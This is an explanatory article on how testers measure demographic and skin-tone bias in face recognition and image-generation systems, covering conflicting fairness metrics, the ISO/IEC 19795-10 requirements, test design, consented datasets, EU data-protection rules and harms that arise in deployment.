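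Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, found the same conflict in published results for five face recognition algorithms. One missed 35% of genuine matches for Asian women and 20% for Asian men, while another missed 10% for the women and 3% for the men. The first algorithm was the least fair of the five when judged by the difference between women's and men's miss rates, but the fairest when judged by their ratio.

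They propose measuring bias by the number of samples a tester would need to detect the gap:

$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the two error rates, and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap, as 1.96 and 0.84 did earlier. With those values, the formula gives 424 pictures per group for error rates of 5% and 10%. A gap that takes more samples to detect counts as less bias. For Asian people, this measure ranks the algorithm with error rates of 10% and 3% first, which seems right. But because it measures how easily a gap can be detected and not how often the algorithm fails, it ranks the one that missed 35% of Asian women second, ahead of three that missed fewer than 20%.

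Inaccurate software can look fair for the same reason. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine AI models that accept pictures and text to score how likely two photographs were to show the same person. After excluding one model that gave only two different scores, they compared false match rates between ethnic groups using four measures. One was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same rate and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the false matches.

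The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had the smallest difference between the highest and lowest groups, at 2 percentage points. But its Gini coefficient was 0.092, worse than Qwen2-VL-2B's 0.059. Qwen2-VL-2B appeared fairer on the Gini measure because it was bad at recognising people in every group. Its error rate was 34%, compared with 5% for FaceLLM-8B, when the threshold was set to make false matches and missed matches equally common.

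At strict thresholds, the ratios became huge or impossible to calculate because some groups had almost no false matches. Small samples probably made this worse. The test had about 670 comparisons between African faces, and only some of those involved two different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of false matches in that group was less than one.

Alsayed's own evidence that measures disagree is weaker. He combined three measures into an index of disagreement and got high values for two algorithms. But in the group results he reports, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order. The index may be high partly because his formula combines accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either.

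Testers who combine results from many subgroups into one score must also choose how to combine them. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond base metric* that different methods can produce conflicting verdicts, and ask testers to justify the one they use. Sanon (2026) reports in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that research by the testing company Fime and academic partners also found that no single measure is reliable. NIST lists several measures for each algorithm, including the ratio of the worst group to the best, the ratio of the worst to the average, and the Gini coefficient, alongside the best and worst error rates.

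### What does the ISO standard require?

ISO/IEC 19795-10 applies to systems that recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other traits. It treats skin lightness as a biological characteristic and ethnicity as a social construct, so a tester can't report one under the name of the other. Before the test starts, the tester must write a plan that states:

- the groups, how the tester will record who belongs to them, and the errors to measure
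- how the tester will compare the groups, and what size of gap matters
- which conditions the tester will vary or hold constant
- how many people the test needs, and the accepted risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap

The plan makes it harder for a company to look at the results and then choose the measure that makes its product look good. According to Öztürk and colleagues, the standard calls for both differences and ratios between groups but doesn't prescribe a single fairness score.

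The ISO/IEC standard also sets no pass mark, leaving regulators and buyers to decide how much difference is acceptable. A company can therefore follow the standard exactly, find a hundredfold difference and still truthfully say that it conformed. A buyer who wants protection from that has to put a limit in the contract.

The standard excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion, so it wouldn't have covered the products tested in *Gender Shades*. It also doesn't cover image generators. ISO/IEC already lists it for revision.

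### How should testers examine image generators and editors?

A generator needs several kinds of test, because it can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | Request | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral prompts | "A person" or "a doctor", in several wordings | How the spread of skin tones compares with a target chosen beforehand |
| Explicit requests | Each skin tone, with the same jobs, hairstyles and settings | How often the picture misses the requested tone, by how much and in which direction |
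| Prompts that imply an appearance | "A German soldier in 1943" | Whether the generator adds variety that contradicts the request |
| Edits of matched photos | The same edits to photos of people with different skin tones | Whether the skin changes, and for whom |

For neutral prompts, 385 pictures give a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points for the share of people with dark skin, while 100 pictures give about 10. By the rule for zero errors, if none of 100 generated doctors has dark skin, the generator might still produce a dark-skinned doctor 3% of the time.

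Prompts that specify a skin tone should pair every tone with the same list of other details. If only the prompts for dark skin mention braids, the tester can't tell whether the generator produced dark skin because of the requested tone or because of the braids.

When a system edits photographs, the source photographs used to test it should have similar poses, lighting and backgrounds. Judges can then compare each edited picture with its original, which removes most of the differences between people. They shouldn't know which picture is the original, and they should count darkening as carefully as lightening. Suppose they see a change in 60 of 200 pictures. A split of 31 lighter and 29 darker could come from random mistakes by the judges, but a split of 45 lighter and 15 darker would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

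An edit unrelated to the person, such as painting the wall blue, is also a useful test. If dark skin still gets lighter, the word "professional" isn't the cause. Comparing the skin with a white collar or another object in the same light can help show whether the editor changed the skin or only brightened the scene.

Testers should test the product that customers use, because a chatbot can rewrite a prompt before it reaches the generator. They should also record the date and version.

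### How often should they repeat the test?

An update can widen a gap between groups as well as narrow it, as NIST has found with successive versions of some face recognition algorithms. Online services can also change without notice, so a customer may want to run a small check each month. But a check with 100 new pictures per group would detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% only about a quarter of the time.

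Reusing the same pictures in each test makes changes easier to see, because the tester can count how many results changed. But a developer who knows the pictures can tune the software to them. The best compromise is to keep one fixed set secret and add some new pictures each time.

### Where can the pictures come from?

Many researchers have used photographs from the web without asking the people in them, who also can't correct a wrong label. Two collections from large companies show an alternative.

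In 2023, Meta released Casual Conversations v2, a dataset of 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia. The participants consented to take part and gave their own age, gender and other details, but trained annotators labelled their skin tone, using both the Fitzpatrick and MST scales. The skin tone labels therefore have the usual problems of human rating.

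Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in November 2025, has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony asked its suppliers to pay participants at least the local minimum wage, and participants can withdraw their consent later. Participants reported their own ancestry, pronouns, age and skin colour, so strangers didn't have to guess. But people in different countries may still mean different things by the same shade.

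Sony's team used FHIBE to test existing software on tasks such as detecting and matching faces. Results varied by task and model, but the software tended to do better on younger people and those with lighter skin. Some models were less accurate for people who used "she/her" pronouns. Because the test recorded more than gender, the team could trace part of this gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group.

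The team also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what crime the person in a photograph had committed. It gave offensive answers more often for people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin, and people who used "he/him" pronouns. Nothing in the pictures suggested a crime, so the answers reflected the model's associations, not errors in recognising what the pictures showed.

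Neither collection is large enough for every purpose. If participants were spread evenly over ten shades and two genders, each group would have 99 people in FHIBE and 278 in Casual Conversations v2. Both are short of the 430 needed to tell a rate of 5% from one of 10%, though several pictures of each person would help a little.

### Is it legal to record race or skin tone?

Testing a system by race requires records of people's race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The GDPR doesn't list skin tone as sensitive data, but a skin tone label attached to an identifiable person can hint at ethnic origin, so a cautious tester would treat it as sensitive too.

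But a company without such records may be unable to find out which people its product fails. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of face recognition. They could use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not be sufficient. They had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

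In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Two EU data protection bodies responded in January 2026 that such processing should stay strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The amended Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It extends the exception but keeps the condition of strict necessity, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The rule is now in a separate article, 4a.

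The strict necessity requirement should make testers consider what data they need. A webcam company testing whether its camera underexposes dark skin would struggle to justify recording its customers' ethnicity. It might also have to explain why it couldn't run the test with paid volunteers or a collection like FHIBE.

The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial features, to sort individuals by inferred race. The ban doesn't cover labelling a lawfully obtained dataset, so it doesn't stop testers from labelling their pictures. But it could apply to a face recognition system that infers each person's race in order to apply a different threshold, even if the aim is to equalise errors.

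Scientific researchers have more freedom, because the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still exempts systems developed and used solely for research. However, the GDPR still protects the people in the pictures.

Companies are now allowed to look for bias, though most are not yet required to. The amendment that allows this also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

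### Can a system pass and still do harm?

A system with equal error rates across skin tones can still harm some groups more than others, because error rates don't determine where an operator installs the system or what staff do after a match. The Federation of American Scientists describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted customers because of bad matches and searched an 11-year-old girl.

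Rite Aid's software also had higher false positive rates in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities, but equalising the rates would not have been enough. Suppose every shop had one false alarm a month, and the chain used the software in 60 shops in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 20 in mostly White ones. Three-quarters of the false alarms would still happen in the mostly Black neighbourhoods.

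Software that recognises people accurately can also harm them, for example by helping a government track an ethnic minority. Critics can therefore argue that a fairness test helps make a bad use look respectable, and that improving the software for dark-skinned people may only expose them to more surveillance.

The best reply is that failing a test can be a reason to stop a deployment, though passing isn't a sufficient reason to go ahead. If critics gave up testing, the surveillance would probably continue, and the people it misidentified would have less evidence to challenge it with. But this reply works only if a pass applies to one stated use. ISO/IEC 19795-10 helps by requiring testers to report how their conditions differ from those in which the system will operate. A pass on passport photographs doesn't cover grainy pictures of a hooded, partly hidden face, like the one that led to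 the arrest of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit.

A test can also include the people who act on the results. A police force could give officers lists of candidates that don't include the culprit, and count how often they choose someone from each group. This would be more informative than assuming that officers catch the system's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that face recognition is often more accurate than people and fails on difficult cases, so reviewers may be unable to correct it. Even if the officers made no mistakes, the trial wouldn't show whether a city's police should be identifying people at a protest.
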